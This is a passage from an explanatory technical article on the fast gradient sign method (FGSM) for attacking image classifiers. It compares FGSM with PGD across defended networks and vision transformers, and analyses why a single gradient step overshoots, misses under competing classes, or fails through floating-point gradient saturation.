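| ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 97.5 | 43.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-28, 100 epochs | 93.0 | 28.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on FGSM, 8/255 | 67.0 | 33.5 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 40 | 26.0 |
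| Trained on FGSM, 8/255, another run | 78.0 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on least-likely, 8/255 | 74.0 | 31.5 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 41 | 21.0 |
| Trained on least-likely, 16/255 | 70.5 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 39 | 27.5 |
| Trained on PGD, 16/255 | 53.5 | 39.0 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 36 | 33.0 |
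| Jacobian regularisation, weight 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation, weight 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 19 | 6.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation, weight 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 22 | 10.0 |
| Clipped weight gradients in training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 41 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 73 | 39.0 |
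| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 67 | 39.0 |
| Nine other published defences (range) | 77.5–90.0 | 40.5–68.0 | 15.5–51.5 | 35.5–66.5 | 8.0–38.5 | 48–70 | 33.5–61.5 |

FGSM is a poor way to tell defended networks from undefended ones. The ordinary 100-epoch ResNet-18 scored 43.0% under FGSM at 8/255, and the network trained on PGD examples at that budget scored 35.0%. The difference is within sampling error, but a reader with only the FGSM column would have no reason to think the second network was the safer one. Under PGD the scores are 0.0% and 29.5%. (One network even did better under FGSM than on clean images, an effect of its training that Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking.)

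### Vision transformers and other current networks

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They survive FGSM about as often as convolutional networks do. Three sources let us compare FGSM with stronger attacks. *Protego* (2025) attacked pretrained transformers on ImageNet. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked both transformers and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) has results for DeiT, a family of transformers in several sizes, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over three training runs.

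The multi-step attack in the table is PGD for the first two sources. For DeiT on ImageNet-100, it is a momentum iterative attack, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step. Accuracies are in per cent, and success rates are calculated by the same subtraction as the earlier figures.

| Source | Network and dataset | ε | Clean | After FGSM | After multi-step | FGSM success | Multi-step success |
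|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Protego* | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.0625 | 79.3 | 39.8 | 4.1 | 50% | 95% |
| | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 0.0625 | 75.8 | 32.7 | 5.1 | 57% | 93% |
| | DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 0.0625 | 72.3 | 25.9 | 0.9 | 64% | 99% |
| Evans and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 95.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 80% | 100% |
| | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 94.7 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 83% | 100% |
| | ViT-L/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 98.1 | 22.7 | 12.1 | 77% | 88% |
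| *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection* | DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet-100 | 8/255 | 64.4 | 18.8 | 0.1 | 71% | 99.8% |
| | DeiT-Small, ImageNet-100 | 8/255 | 80.9 | 40.7 | 0.9 | 50% | 99% |
| | DeiT-Base, ImageNet-100 | 8/255 | 81.5 | 45.4 | 1.7 | 44% | 98% |

The exact budget in the *Protego* rows is uncertain because the perturbation sizes it measured don't match the stated ε. But the measured sizes for FGSM and PGD are almost identical, so the comparison between the two attacks should hold.

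Whether a network is a transformer is a poor predictor of how often FGSM will fool it. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Korotkova and Katrutsa found a transformer much easier to fool than a convolutional network. At 8/255 their ViT kept 22.6% accuracy and their ResNet-56 kept 50.7%, for success rates of 77% and 46%. Evans and colleagues, however, found the transformer slightly harder to fool than either ResNet.

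Larger DeiT networks resisted FGSM better, but much of that advantage disappeared under stronger attacks. DeiT-Base kept 45.4% accuracy under FGSM, 11.0% under ten steps of the basic iterative method, and 1.7% under the momentum attack. A random start before the single gradient step, which had also helped Tramèr and colleagues, made FGSM much stronger. With it, the three networks had accuracies of 6.6%, 21.9% and 26.6%, from smallest to largest, and the success rate on DeiT-Base rose from 44% to 67%.

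Larger budgets made FGSM more successful in these newer tests, but at very different rates. When Korotkova and Katrutsa raised ε from 8/255 to 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range, FGSM's success rate on ResNet-56 rose from 46% to 78%. On the ViT it rose only from 77% to 87%, but the remaining accuracy of 12.7% was already close to the 10% that random guessing would score on ten classes. Evans and colleagues report that accuracy fell more steeply for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It dropped from 42.1% at ε = 0.02 to 22.8%, 10.0% and 4.5% at 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Another of their tables gives the same 10.0% for ε = 0.03, so the exact budgets are doubtful, but accuracy probably did fall as the budget grew.

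PGD's success rate is sometimes very close to 100%, but not always. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), it fooled a ViT-B/16 99.9% of the time, but the ViT-L/16 kept 12.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

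## When is a single gradient step the best attack, and when does it miss?

If every entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the allowed range, no attack with the same budget can raise the loss more than FGSM. A linear model with two classes always meets this condition, so FGSM fools it whenever any attack could. Even then, FGSM may not reach 100% success, because some images can lie too far from the decision boundary for any change within the budget to fool the model. On other models, FGSM can also miss adversarial examples that exist, because several wrong classes may pull the gradient in different directions or the gradient may change between the original image and the end of the step.

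### Two classes and a linear model

Logistic regression multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A positive total means one class and a negative total means the other. If y is +1 or −1 depending on the true class, the margin is

m = y(w · x + b)

and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls, so maximising the loss is the same task as minimising the margin.

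The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −y·w times the probability of the wrong class. That probability changes as the pixels change, but it is always positive, so the signs stay the same. FGSM moves the image to x − εy·sign(w), and before any clipping the new margin is

m′ = m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = m − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is shorthand for the sum of the weights' absolute values. Changing pixel i by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and FGSM gets this maximum from every pixel at once. No other attack with the same budget can do better, and the model misclassifies the result only if ε‖w‖₁ is greater than m.

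Suppose a linear model for 28 × 28 images has 784 weights with an average absolute value of 0.02. Then ‖w‖₁ is 15.68, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 lowers every margin by 3.92. That is enough to make the model misclassify an image with a margin of 3, but no attack with the same ε can do so for an image with a margin of 5. FGSM's success rate is the share of correctly classified images with margins below 3.92, which could be 99% or 40% depending on the model and the images.

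The 3-versus-7 model of Goodfellow and colleagues has an error rate at the high end, 99% at ε = 0.25, which means that 0.25‖w‖₁ exceeded the margin of nearly every image.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes to each pixel have such a large effect. With n pixels and an average weight size of a, FGSM lowers the margin by ε·a·n, so the drop grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise is much weaker because its effects mostly cancel out. If all 784 weights in the example had size 0.02, randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by 0.25 would typically change the margin by about 0.14, 1/28 as much as FGSM would.

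*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states in general terms that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant everywhere within the budget. Constant signs are enough, however. In logistic regression, FGSM finds the best perturbation because the signs of the gradient stay constant, even though its size varies.

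### Three classes

FGSM can fail on a linear model even when an adversarial example exists within the budget. Take an image with two pixels, a perturbation budget of ε = 1, and three classes: the true one and two rivals, A and B. Both rivals' logits are 3 below the true class's. The rivals' weights differ from the true class's by (3, −1) for A and (−1, 3) for B. Relative to the true class's logit, brightening the first pixel by 1 raises A's logit by 3 and lowers B's by 1, while brightening the second by 1 lowers A's by 1 and raises B's by 3.

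The cross-entropy gradient adds up these differences, weighting each by the probability the model gives that rival. A and B start with equal probabilities, about 4.5% each, so the gradient points along (3, −1) + (−1, 3) = (2, 2), and FGSM brightens both pixels.

| Change to the two pixels | A's gain | B's gain | Loss afterwards | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | Correct |
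| (+1, +1), chosen by FGSM | 2 | 2 | 0.55 | Correct |
| (+1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 1.31 | A |

FGSM moves the input slightly towards both rival classes, A and B, but not far enough towards either to change the prediction. It doesn't even find the highest loss, which it is meant to maximize. The logits are linear here, but the loss isn't. As A's logit rises above B's, A's probability grows and the gradient turns towards A's weights. FGSM computes its only gradient before this happens.

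More steps wouldn't help if the attack started from the original image, because A and B would stay tied and every gradient would point along (2, 2). A random start can break the tie. Once one rival is more than three times as probable as the other, one entry of the gradient changes sign and the attack moves toward the correct corner. In this example, about 74% of random starts within the budget are far enough from the tie for small steps to succeed.

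A more reliable fix is to attack each rival class separately, by maximising its logit minus the true class's. In a linear model the gradient of this difference is constant, so one step is the best possible attack for that rival. The step raises the difference by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences. For A that is 1 × (3 + 1) = 4, which is more than the gap of 3, so the attack succeeds. An adversarial example exists within the budget if and only if at least one rival can gain more than its gap, so nine such steps are enough to check for one in a linear model with ten classes.

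Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, built a PGD attack called MultiTargeted on this idea. They compared it with ordinary PGD on a million random linear models with one input and three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always did. Ordinary PGD never failed when both wrong classes could outscore the true class. When only one could, it succeeded 92.39% of the time, because a run could start where the other wrong class's score was closer to the true class's, then move to the wrong end of the range trying to close that gap.

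MultiTargeted is proven to find the best perturbation for a linear model if it has at least one run per rival class. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks in general. On an adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry's group published as a challenge, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36%, and carefully tuned ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing it to 88.21%.

Competition between rival classes should make FGSM fail mainly on images that even a perfect attack could only just push over the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class in a linear model with many classes. Yet FGSM produced a 99.9% error rate on their ten-digit linear classifier at ε = 0.25. With a budget that large, even a compromise between rivals is more than enough to change the prediction. Korotkova and Katrutsa's FGSM attack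 on logistic regression at ε = 0.05 left 18% of digits correctly classified, and a step aimed at one rival might have succeeded on some of them.

### Stepping over an adversarial example

In a deep network, the logits themselves bend. Suppose that as the attack moves a fraction t of the way along the full FGSM step, the margin is

m(t) = 4|t − 0.5| − 1.

| Fraction of the step, t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
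|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The model misclassifies every image between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. Half the FGSM step would therefore have worked, but FGSM goes straight to t = 1, where the margin is back at 1 and the model classifies the image as confidently as the original. An attack with steps of 0.2 reaches a misclassified image at its second step, t = 0.4. Its third step takes it to 0.6, where the slope has reversed, so it then moves back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, both misclassified. Real networks can have sharp turns like this where units such as ReLU or max-pooling switch during the step.

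For smooth curves, a second-order approximation shows the same thing. If g is the gradient, s is its sign and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point, then a step of size ε changes the loss by about

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² · sᵀHs.

An FGSM step of size ε changes the loss by approximately ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε²sᵀHs, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, and s = sign(g). FGSM chooses its step using only the first term. Doubling ε doubles that term but quadruples the second, so a negative second term outweighs the first once ε is large enough. With ‖g‖₁ = 10 and sᵀHs = −200, this approximation puts the loss 0.25 above its original value at ε = 0.05 and back at that value at ε = 0.1.

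Andriushchenko and Flammarion use this kind of expansion to explain why a random start helps in adversarial training with FGSM. With the usual settings for a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a random start reduces the typical change per pixel from 8 to about 7, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Shorter steps could also partly explain why random starts made FGSM a stronger attack on Inception v3 and the DeiT transformers.

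Overshooting explains why a larger budget doesn't always make FGSM more successful. An L∞ budget defines a box around the original image, and FGSM tests only one point in it, a corner. For an MNIST image, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. When ε grows, FGSM tests a corner further out in the same direction and no longer tests the old one. In the example above, it would succeed with half the budget and fail with all of it. Overshooting is probably also why Kurakin and colleagues found their one-step attack towards the least likely class weaker at ε = 16 than at ε = 8.

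Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *SORA*. They ran FGSM at many budgets on a network whose loss was strongly curved because it had been trained on single-step attacks at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at ε = 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. Testing only at 6/255 would have missed how much easier the network was to fool at 2/255.

An attacker can guard against overshooting by trying many step lengths in the FGSM direction, which requires computing only one gradient. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes such a sweep, with step sizes from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001, as part of a test of how linear a network is. A sweep would find the error in the overshoot example, but it can't find adversarial examples that lie in other directions.

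The error in that example lies halfway along the step, inside the box, where FGSM doesn't search. Andriushchenko and Flammarion have some indirect evidence that skipping the interior is not the main reason FGSM misses. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples forced onto corners of the box. These networks kept 50.6% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 50.5% after training on ordinary PGD examples and 0% after training on FGSM examples. They conclude that using several steps to find a good corner is what matters. But the experiment compares training methods, so it doesn't show how many images have adversarial examples only in the interior.

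Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that the sign function weakens the attack by turning the step away from the true gradient. In their example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), and the sign step (1, 1) points about 34 degrees away from it. But when each pixel can change by at most ε, minimising that angle is the wrong goal. If the loss is linear, a full sign step raises it by 0.5ε + 0.1ε = 0.6ε. Their alternative scales the gradient to the same length as the sign step, then clips each pixel's change to ε. This moves the pixels by ε and 0.28ε and raises the loss by only 0.53ε. Their method may do better where the loss is curved. They report gains of up to 27.5% for untargeted black-box attacks, but this is mostly evidence about transfer and multi-step attacks, not about a single white-box step.

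### Predicting how large a step is needed

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, used the linear approximation to predict the smallest ε that would fool a network on a given image. They derived the prediction for a version of FGSM that follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, instead of its sign. For small steps, each logit changes in proportion to ε. If rival j is behind the true class by a gap Δⱼ and catches up at a rate rⱼ, it should overtake at

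εⱼ = Δⱼ / rⱼ

and the smallest of these values over all rivals is the predicted threshold. The rates come from the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. For logistic regression and ordinary FGSM, the same reasoning gives m/‖w‖₁, the exact threshold from before.

In the cat example with logits of 5, 2 and 1, dog is 3 behind cat and fox is 4 behind. If dog catches up at a rate of 30 per unit of ε and fox at 50, fox overtakes cat at ε = 0.08, before dog would at 0.10. In practice the runner-up nearly always overtakes first, as Cubuk and colleagues found in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50 on the 0–255 scale.

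The formula also shows that a large margin alone doesn't protect an image. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the gaps and the rates by 10, so the threshold stays the same.

On the MNIST test images, the predicted thresholds were close to the true thresholds when those were small. The predictions were less accurate for images that needed larger steps, as one would expect if the network is not linear.

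They then measured how the number of errors grows with the budget, counting the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack. For small budgets it followed a power law,

drop in accuracy ≈ A · εᴮ

with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its gradient-following version and PGD. An exponent near 1 means that doubling the budget roughly doubles the errors. They found this across linear models, convolutional networks and ImageNet classifiers, and even for a network that had memorised MNIST images with randomly shuffled labels. The one-step attack towards the least likely class had exponents between 1.8 and 2.5, so doubling a small budget multiplied its errors by roughly 3.5 to 5.7.

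They argue that the exponent is near 1 because the gaps between the top two logits are spread about evenly near zero. About twice as many images have a gap below 0.2 as below 0.1, so a step that closes twice the gap fools the network on about twice as many images. To derive this, they assumed that the logits are independent, which they recognised might not hold for a real network. But when they measured the gaps in trained networks, the distribution near zero had the predicted shape.

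The power law held only for very small changes. On ImageNet it held for budgets below 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. On CIFAR-10 it held up to about 1.

At larger budgets, FGSM's error rate grows more slowly. At ε = 0.2, FGSM had already lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet model tested by 10 to 25 percentage points. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Inception v3 lost only 36 points at ε = 2 and 4 more at ε = 16. If errors had kept growing in proportion to ε, even the most resistant of the models tested at ε = 0.2 would have been close to complete failure at ε = 2.

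Cubuk and colleagues suggest that errors at small and large budgets come from two different mechanisms. The linear formula can't explain the plateau, because it predicts that any wrong class whose score is gaining on the correct class's will overtake it at a large enough budget. A shortage of adversarial examples can't explain it either, at least on that network, because the best iterative attack succeeded on about 99% of images at ε = 16. So most of the images that survive FGSM at that budget do so because it stepped to the wrong place.

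### Are networks close to linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as ReLU and maxout partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay in the range where sigmoids are nearly linear. If a network behaves like a linear model around an image, many tiny pixel changes should add up as they do in logistic regression, and FGSM should work well. Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence for their hypothesis.

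*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with high probability, one step along the gradient changes the predicted class of a network with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. The network has a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. For an input with d entries and length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, while the second derivatives are much smaller, roughly 1/√d. The gradient therefore hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √d, and a step of roughly constant length, only about 1/√d as long as the input, is enough to change the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) has a similar result for a wider range of activation functions.

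The proof allows the step to be as long as needed, within a constant factor, and measures its overall length instead of the change to each pixel. It also doesn't account for how training changes the weights. Bubeck and colleagues call the proof a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis, but they note that adversarially trained networks can resist single-step attacks and still fail against multi-step ones.

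Experiments on trained networks seem to contradict the idea that a network is linear around an image. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to divide the line between two images into the exact pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. They counted the pieces between an image and its FGSM example, using only examples that the network classified differently from the original, and compared the count with that for a random perturbation of the same size. If the network were linear around the image, each line would be a single piece. The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, and usually more than the random lines did. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random pieces was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

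They also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, because crossing many pieces would matter little if the slope were almost the same on all of them. The average difference was more than 250%. They concluded that their results falsify the assumption behind the linearity hypothesis.

A 2016 experiment had found nearly the opposite. It used an iterative search to look for the closest possible adversarial example to each of the first 1,000 test images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the straight line from each image to its adversarial example, the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

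Both results can be right because they come from different measurements. The 2016 experiment tracked one logit along a line chosen by a many-step search, while Sotoudeh and Thakur compared whole gradients, with an entry for every pixel, along the FGSM line. A logit's graph can be nearly straight even if it is made of many short pieces, and the gradient can change a great deal in directions that don't affect that graph.

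A correlation above 0.9 also doesn't guarantee that the gradient at the original image is useful to an attacker. Between 0 and 1, the curve t² has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, even though its slope at 0 is zero. If a logit followed this curve, an attacker couldn't use its slope at the original image to choose a direction. But a large change in the gradient doesn't necessarily hurt FGSM. If every entry grew to 3.5 times its original size, the gradient would change by 250%, but the signs would stay the same and FGSM would still reach the best corner.

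Neither experiment included images that survived attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur kept only successful FGSM examples, and the 2016 lines all ended in adversarial examples. The results are evidence of how straight the path to an error can be, but we can't use them to estimate how many of FGSM's failures come from curvature.

A measure of direction is more useful for that purpose. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.85 for an untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training on FGSM examples first raised it to about 0.95. While it stayed high, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so extra steps gain very little when gradients are this closely aligned.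 Further training on FGSM examples can destroy that alignment within an epoch.

Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients before and after the attack's own step instead of using a random point. For small steps, the cosine between the two gradients drops below 1 by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. This drop depends only on the part of the curvature that turns the gradient, not the part that changes its length. The cosine is therefore more relevant to FGSM than the 250% figure, although a gradient can turn without changing any of the signs that FGSM uses.

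In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply a network's activation functions bend, then adversarially trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative of the activation function was between 4 and 10. They attribute this to how the loss curves as the weights change, which affects how well training generalises. FGSM overshoots because of how the loss curves as the pixels change, with the weights fixed, so their result doesn't show which activation functions would make FGSM miss.

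Even a perfectly reliable gradient can't fool a model if the budget is too small. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small Fashion-MNIST networks, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Gradients at successive steps agreed about equally in both, although the networks' accuracies under attack were very different. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them much better, because one network took longer to fool.

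## Why does a very confident model give the attack a bad gradient?

The more confident a model is in the right answer, the smaller the gradient of its cross-entropy loss. A small gradient doesn't hurt FGSM as long as its signs are right. But computers store a limited number of digits, and at very high confidence part of the gradient rounds to zero, which can flip signs. At still higher confidence the whole gradient rounds to zero, and FGSM returns the original image unchanged.

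### The gradient at the logits

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its softmax probability. If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

where K is the number of classes. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other logit it is pᵢ. So the gradient at the logits is the list of probabilities minus a "one-hot" label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else.

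For the cat photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1, this gives −0.064 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for fox. Logits five times as large (25, 10 and 5) would give the same prediction, but the entry for cat would be about −0.0000003, some 200,000 times smaller in magnitude.

Backpropagation multiplies each entry by that logit's gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the same weighted sum over rivals as in the three-class example:

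∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes.

With a single wrong class, as in logistic regression, confidence changes only the gradient's size, so in exact arithmetic FGSM would produce the same candidate example at 94% confidence as at 99.99999%. With several wrong classes, confidence also changes how much each one contributes to the gradient. Dog has 2.7 times the weight of fox in the original example and about 150 times with the larger logits. If anything, this should help FGSM, because the step is less of a compromise between the wrong classes.

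### Where the digits run out

A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. It can store 0.00000004 accurately, but 1.00000004 rounds to 1.

Standard software runs into this limit. PyTorch's source code, in Debian's *softmax.cpp*, computes the logarithm of each probability as

v − max − log(sum(exp(v − max)))

where v is the class's logit and max is the highest logit. For a correctly classified image, the highest logit belongs to the true class, so the sum is 1 plus a small term for each rival. With one serious rival and a margin of 17, that term is e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, and the sum rounds to 1. Its logarithm is then 0, the true class's probability is exactly 1, and p_y − 1 is exactly 0. The rival's own probability doesn't go through that addition, so it survives.

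The table shows what happens with one rival, if the backward pass recovers the probabilities from these logarithms.

| Margin | Exact size of both terms | Computed rival term | Computed true-class term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16.5 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
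| 105 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 17, the computed gradient still includes the term that raises the rival's logit but not the term that lowers the true class's. Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises dog's logit at a rate of 1 and cat's at a rate of 3. An attack on the cat photograph should darken that pixel, because brightening it raises cat's logit more than dog's. Without the cat term, the gradient entry is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full ε, however small the entry is.

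At a margin of 105, the gradient is zero. Its sign is also zero, so FGSM changes no pixels, however large the perturbation budget.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the margins at which even the largest rival's term becomes zero. The table lists them alongside the margins at which the true-class term rounds to zero, assuming there is one rival and every operation uses the stated format.

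| Number format | True-class term rounds to zero above | Every term rounds to zero above |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.44 |

At margins between the two listed in each row, the gradient FGSM uses looks usable but may point the wrong way, which is harder to notice than a gradient of all zeros.

### Saturation in ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found saturation in networks with ordinary training. They looked most closely at a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, trained without a penalty on large weights. At ε = 8/255, the images on which FGSM failed had an average margin of 18.73, compared with 7.20 for those on which it succeeded. The gradient was about 60 times smaller on the images where FGSM failed,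 and many of them had a loss below 10⁻⁸. If computed with PyTorch's formula in 32-bit arithmetic, those losses must be exactly zero, because the smallest positive value the formula can return for a correctly classified image is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

To test whether images with large margins survive simply because they are harder to fool, Lee and Chandrakasan attacked the survivors again with the same budget and a better gradient. They stepped in the direction that lowers the loss for the second most likely class, but still counted any wrong label as a success. When the model is nearly certain of the true class, this loss is roughly equal to the margin, so it is far from zero. Its gradient at the logits is about −1 for the second class and +1 for the true class, and both values are much too large to be rounded to zero.

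They tried this on eight networks at ε = 4/255. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a second repair in the "smoothed units" column and ordinary PGD in the last column for comparison.

| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | + second class | + smoothed units | + both | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
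| CIFAR-10, small network | 84.75 | 19.50 | 10.79 | 18.41 | 8.74 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, small with batch normalisation | 87.09 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 26.92 | 6.89 | 6.26 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 91.65 | 21.90 | 11.34 | 15.87 | 5.94 | 0.02 |
| SVHN, small with batch normalisation | 94.29 | 28.60 | 23.81 | 24.35 | 19.10 | 2.80 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28 | 95.42 | 49.74 | 45.46 | 39.69 | 34.30 | 4.06 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 50.32 | 11.32 | 7.44 | 11.30 | 7.44 | 7.94 |
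| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 50.72 | 4.16 | 3.22 | 3.82 | 3.06 | 0.64 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 57.24 | 19.78 | 3.36 | 18.24 | 2.88 | 2.02 |

Aiming at the second class fooled almost half of the survivors on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and five-sixths of those on the TinyImageNet WideResNet. It fooled only 9% on the SVHN WideResNet, so most of the survivors there need another explanation.

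The smoothed units address a problem from the previous section, the sharp turns where parts of a network switch on or off. A ReLU unit that is off for the original image passes no gradient back, even if the attack is about to switch it on. In the small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step at 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and changed which value was largest in 20.60% of the max-pooling windows, which pass on only their largest value. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both operations with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, then classified the result with the original network. Smoothing alone lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on five of the eight networks but by 10 points on the SVHN WideResNet. With both repairs, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet fell to 5.94%.

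These gains somewhat overstate the effect of the repairs. The repaired attack ran only on images on which plain FGSM had failed, so it was a second attempt, or up to a fourth in the "both" column. Plain FGSM has no randomness, so repeating it would have changed nothing.

The comparison below, on the small network, helps separate the effect of the repair from the effect of trying again. Each row shows the result of one more attempt, with ε = 4/255, on the inputs that had not fooled the network.

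| Second attempt | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 19.50% |
| Same loss, logits divided by 10 | 13.77% |
| Same loss, logits divided by 50 | 15.24% |
| Same loss, logits divided by 100 | 15.38% |
| Aim at a random class | 14.59% |
| Aim at the least likely class | 17.62% |
| Aim at the second most likely class | 10.79% |

Dividing the logits by 10 mainly undoes the rounding without choosing a new target, so the drop of almost 6 points is good evidence that saturation was causing the attack to fail on some images. Larger divisors probably did worse because they make all nine wrong classes about equally likely, so the step moves partly toward each of them. Aiming at the least likely class also avoids saturation, but that class is usually hard to reach in one small step.

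The size of the weights also matters, as we would expect if large logits cause the bad gradient. On the small network, aiming at the second class lowered accuracy by 8.71 points without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and by 4.48 points with it. On a version four times as wide, it lowered accuracy by 19.48 points.

A transferred attack slightly outperformed the white-box one on the small network at 8/255. The substitute had the same design and initial weights as the target but was trained with weight decay. FGSM examples made on the substitute left the target with 13.22% accuracy, compared with 14.04% for FGSM using the target's own gradients. Aiming the white-box attack at the second class cut accuracy to 3.08%. Lee and Chandrakasan also plotted the loss around one image that only the transferred attack had fooled. The loss stayed flat along the target's own gradient, even at twice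 the budget, but rose easily along the substitute's gradient.

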